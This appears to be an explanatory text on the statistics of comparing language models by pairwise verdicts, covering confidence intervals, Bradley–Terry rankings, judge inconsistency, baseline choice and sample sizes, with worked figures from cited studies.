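The Wilson interval gives a range of long-run win rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed one. If p is the win rate among n decided comparisons, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, then

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

A won 45 of 80 decided comparisons, and the interval for its win rate runs from 45% to 67%, so B could still be the better system. Four times as many pairs make the interval about half as wide. At a win rate of 56%, it runs from 49.1% to 62.7% on 200 decided pairs and from 52.5% to 59.4% on 800.

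A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly with few pairs or lopsided results. If a system wins ten comparisons out of ten, it gives an interval of 100% to 100%, while Wilson's gives 72% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against methods like the simpler formula for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. AG2 reports each win rate with a Wilson interval and the number of ties.

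Wilson's formula is for comparisons with only two possible results, so it does not directly fit a win rate that counts ties as half wins. The evaluator can instead score each comparison as 1, 0.5 or 0 and divide the standard deviation of the scores by √n to get a standard error. A's win rate is then 55%, with an interval of about 46–64%.

Evaluators can also calculate in advance how many pairs they need. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of decided comparisons needed for an 80% chance of detecting the better system, using a one-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate. The test needs 617 comparisons if the better system's true win rate is 55%, 153 if it is 60%, and 37 if it is 70%. If a fifth of pairs tie, getting 617 decided comparisons takes 771 pairs. By the same calculation, a developer with 200 questions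 and no ties can expect to detect a true win rate of about 59% or more, but will often miss a smaller improvement.

All these figures cover only the uncertainty from the evaluator's sample of prompts, not the judge's biases, which adding prompts does not remove.

### Several verdicts on one prompt

Wilson's formula also assumes that the verdicts are independent, which verdicts on the same pair are not. Survey researchers measure how much this reduces the effective sample size with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models:

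design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of verdicts per prompt and ρ (rho) is the correlation between verdicts on the same prompt. If four annotators judge the same 200 pairs and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so their 800 verdicts give as much information as 320 independent ones. The interval around a 56% win rate is then 50.5–61.3%. If the four annotators always agreed, ρ would be 1 and the 800 verdicts would give as much information as 200 independent ones.

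Evaluators can avoid estimating ρ by averaging the verdicts on each prompt and calculating the standard error from the 200 averages. They can also use a bootstrap, as in the model-comparison library *evalci* (2026). The program draws 200 prompts at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the verdicts on each one and recalculates the win rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the win rates form the interval.

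*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that the same problem arises when several questions concern one passage or one question appears in several languages. The evaluator should then average or resample whole groups of related questions. *GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50 groups, because with fewer the standard error tends to be too small.

### Repeating the judge

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows mathematically that running an LLM judge again on the same pairs reduces only the noise in the judge's verdicts, not the variation between prompts. Adding annotators has the same limitation.

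Suppose a judge usually prefers A on half the prompts and B on the other half, and departs from its usual choice in 14% of runs, close to the average Yagubyan measured.

| Design | Judge calls | Standard error of the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, judged once | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 200 prompts, judged 11 times | 2,200 | 2.7 points |
| 200 prompts, judged any number of times | unlimited | at least 2.5 points |
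| 2,200 prompts, judged once | 2,200 | 1.1 points |

Running the judge more than once on the same pair makes sense when the verdict on that particular pair matters, or when there are no more prompts to use. For estimating a win rate, it is much better to use the extra calls on new prompts.

Having the systems answer the same questions again can reduce noise more than judging the old answers again. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models on benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong, and found that randomness in the models' answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of the difference between two models was about 4 points with one answer per problem and 1–2 points after averaging over many answers. The gain may differ for pairwise verdicts, which Wang did not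 study.

### Strengths from wins and losses

With more than two systems, win rates are hard to compare because a 60% win rate against a weak opponent may be less impressive than 45% against a strong one. The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by giving each system a strength, s:

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if A beats B 60% of the time, A is 1.5 times as strong as B. If B also beats C 60% of the time, A is 2.25 times as strong as C, and the model predicts that A will beat C in 2.25/3.25, or 69%, of comparisons. These predictions depend only on the ratios between strengths, so the strengths don't measure absolute quality.

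To fit the model, software looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. It can start with equal strengths and update each one repeatedly:

new strength = old strength × actual wins / expected wins

The procedure calculates each system's expected wins from the formula and the current strengths, then raises the strength of any system that has won more often than expected. It stops when every system's expected and actual wins match. The procedure can't give a finite strength to a system that has won every comparison, or put two groups of systems on one scale if no member of one has faced a member of the other.

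Leaderboards often convert each strength s to a chess-style rating, 400 × log₁₀(s). A 60% win rate then corresponds to a lead of 70 points. The Elo system uses the same scale but updates the ratings after each comparison, so the result depends on the order of the comparisons. Levtsov and Ustalov chose Bradley–Terry over Elo for this reason.

The basic model has no ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to count each tie as half a win for both systems, and a more elaborate one by Rao and Kupper:

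P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + νs_j)

The value ν (nu) controls how common ties are. If ν is 1.5 and two systems are equally strong, each wins 40% of the time and they tie 20% of the time. If one is four times as strong as the other, they tie 13% of the time. Tang and colleagues found that draws depend little on the gap in ratings, which is evidence against this part of the model.

Results may not fit a single scale. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, but A beats C only 45% of the time instead of the 69% that Bradley–Terry would predict from the first two results. With 100 comparisons for each pair, A has 105 wins, B has 100 and C has 95. Fitted to all three pairs, Bradley–Terry still ranks them A, B, C, but it predicts win rates of 52% for A against B, 52% for B against C and 53% for A against C. Each prediction is about 8 points off. The ranking alone doesn't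 show these errors, but the evaluator can find them by comparing the predicted and observed win rates for each pair.

### Cycles in a judge's preferences

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such cycles using instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that normally compares every model with one fixed baseline. For each of four trios of models, two OpenAI judges compared every pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4–8% of instructions, most often when the three models were similar in ability. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21–23%. Picking the winner of each pair at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much more consistent than chance.

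Position bias caused many of these cycles, but GPT-4-Turbo also produced some on instructions where swapping the answers never changed its preference. Xu and colleagues suggest that a judge may use different criteria for different pairs. It might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for completeness. Asking the judge to reason before giving a verdict reduced its position bias but increased the number of cycles.

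*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarises other research as showing that cycles are common and that weaker judges produce more of them. But Zarei and colleagues found that cycles made up at most 1.7% of the trios of summaries in which a judge chose the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. In some settings only 117 to 161 of the 800 trios met that condition, so the verdicts were coherent mainly where the judge had a stable preference.

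Cycles on single instructions largely average out. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models over the whole benchmark, showing each pair of outputs in both orders, and found no three models whose overall win rates formed a cycle. Smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo, as a competitor, won 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Under Bradley–Terry, GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

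Even so, the ranking depended on the baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models had the same position in any two rankings. This is a strict test because two nearly equal models can swap places by chance, so inconsistent preferences may not explain all of the changes.

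Comparing all pairs and fitting Bradley–Terry removed the need for a baseline. After adjusting for answer length, the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking (Kendall's tau) rose from 0.821 to 0.863. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so the improvement puts four more pairs in the same order as the human ranking.

### Why a middling baseline works best

Evaluators often choose a very strong model as the baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this choice with 22 models, five open judges and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. They used each model as the baseline in turn and compared the resulting ranking with one based on all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model. The ranking it produced differed from the all-pairs ranking on the order of about 5 of the 231 pairs of models. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest model, with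 about 21 pairs ordered differently. Very weak models also made poor baselines.

An extreme baseline wastes comparisons. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, and when two models both lose to the baseline, their losses say little about which of them is better. If a share q of the models beat the baseline on a prompt, then the share of pairs that the prompt separates is roughly

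2q(1 − q)

The share of model pairs that get different verdicts against the same baseline is 50% when half the models beat it, 18% when a tenth do, and zero when none do. The judges in this study could also mark a win as slight or clear, which separated some pairs of models that had both lost. Even so, verdicts against o3 differed for only 45% of pairs, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the most informative baseline.

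This loss raises the number of prompts needed to rank two models by comparing each with a baseline. If the better model wins on 55% of the prompts that separate the two, the ranking needs 617 informative prompts. Getting that many takes 1,012 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the baseline and 1,372 with o3. Arena-Hard has too few prompts for either baseline.

Using the worst baseline instead of the best lowered the correlation with the human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. The choice of judge changed the correlation by 0.18, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the baseline matters about as much as the judge. But they compared the best and worst of 22 baselines with the best and worst of only five judges, and a larger set tends to have a wider range. A good baseline also can't make up for a poor judge, since even the rankings based on all pairs had correlations of only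 0.33 to 0.51 with the human ranking.

Whether a baseline is middling depends on the systems under test, so an evaluator comparing several top models needs a stronger one. A small pilot can help find it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues could identify the least informative baselines with just ten prompts. If the question is whether a new version improves on the current one, the current version is the natural baseline, however strong it is.

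### The cost of many systems

Comparing every pair of n systems takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per prompt, which is 3 for three systems, 45 for ten and 231 for 22. On Arena-Hard's 750 prompts, 22 systems need 173,250 comparisons, or twice as many if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Using one of the 22 as a baseline for the others takes 15,750. For three systems, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs, which takes no more comparisons than comparing each system with an outside baseline.

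A Swiss-system tournament is a compromise in which each system meets opponents with a similar record, so few of the comparisons are one-sided. *PsychePass* (2026), which tests language models as therapists, used four such rounds and got nearly the same ranking as from comparing all pairs, at about half the cost. Xu and colleagues designed a version for adding a new model to a leaderboard. It refits the Bradley–Terry strengths as results come in and uses them to choose the next opponent, narrowing down the new model's rank much as a binary search would. On a leaderboard of 20, the new model meets 5 opponents instead of 19. The resulting rankings matched human rankings almost as well as those from all pairs.

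Sorting methods such as the one by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues save even more verdicts, but errors can accumulate. Sorting 22 systems typically takes at least 70 pairwise decisions, and if each has a 5% chance of being wrong, three or four mistakes are likely. The researchers therefore vary the permitted error from one decision to the next, balancing the quality of the ranking against the number of verdicts. Sorting also relies on consistent preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, their order depends on which pairs the method compared.

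Comparing many systems also increases the chance of finding a difference that isn't there. If 22 systems were equally good, testing all 231 pairs at the 5% level would produce about 12 false differences on average. *evalci* can correct for this with Holm's method, which orders the results from smallest p-value to largest and applies the strictest threshold to the first. With 231 pairs, the first p-value must be below 0.05/231, or about 0.0002, the second below 0.05/230, and so on until one fails.

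### When overall scores give a steadier ranking

Levtsov and Ustalov found that overall scores gave more reliable rankings than pairwise comparisons on tasks with known answers. The model whose output was closer to the correct answer won each comparison, without any human or LLM judges. Their study therefore shows how the two ways of combining results perform when the verdicts are sound.

In one task, detecting toxic comments, XGBoost had the lowest accuracy of nine models, at 75%, but the highest Bradley–Terry strength. It always answered 0 or 1, while the others gave values in between. When XGBoost was right, its 1 beat a rival's 0.95, and this narrow win counted as much as a loss in which XGBoost was completely wrong. Rounding every model's answers to 0 or 1 moved XGBoost to last place and raised the correlation between the Bradley–Terry ranking and accuracy from −0.23 to 0.93, although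 88% of comparisons then tied.

A pairwise ranking needs more comparisons to stabilize when ties are frequent, because each tie provides little information about which model is better. In a simulation with text generators, the pairwise ranking still had a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking by average score when half the comparisons were ties. Levtsov and Ustalov warn that this result depends on how close the models are and how many comparisons the evaluator collects.

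Pairwise rankings change less than rankings based on overall error when a model makes rare but large errors. When the researchers added long random strings to 5% of the generators' outputs, two overall measures of error put the damaged models near the bottom, while the pairwise ranking changed little. Whether this is an advantage depends on the use. A chatbot that is slightly better than its rival on 95% of questions and gives dangerous advice on the other 5% would have a win rate of 95%. A developer who relies on win rates should count serious failures separately.
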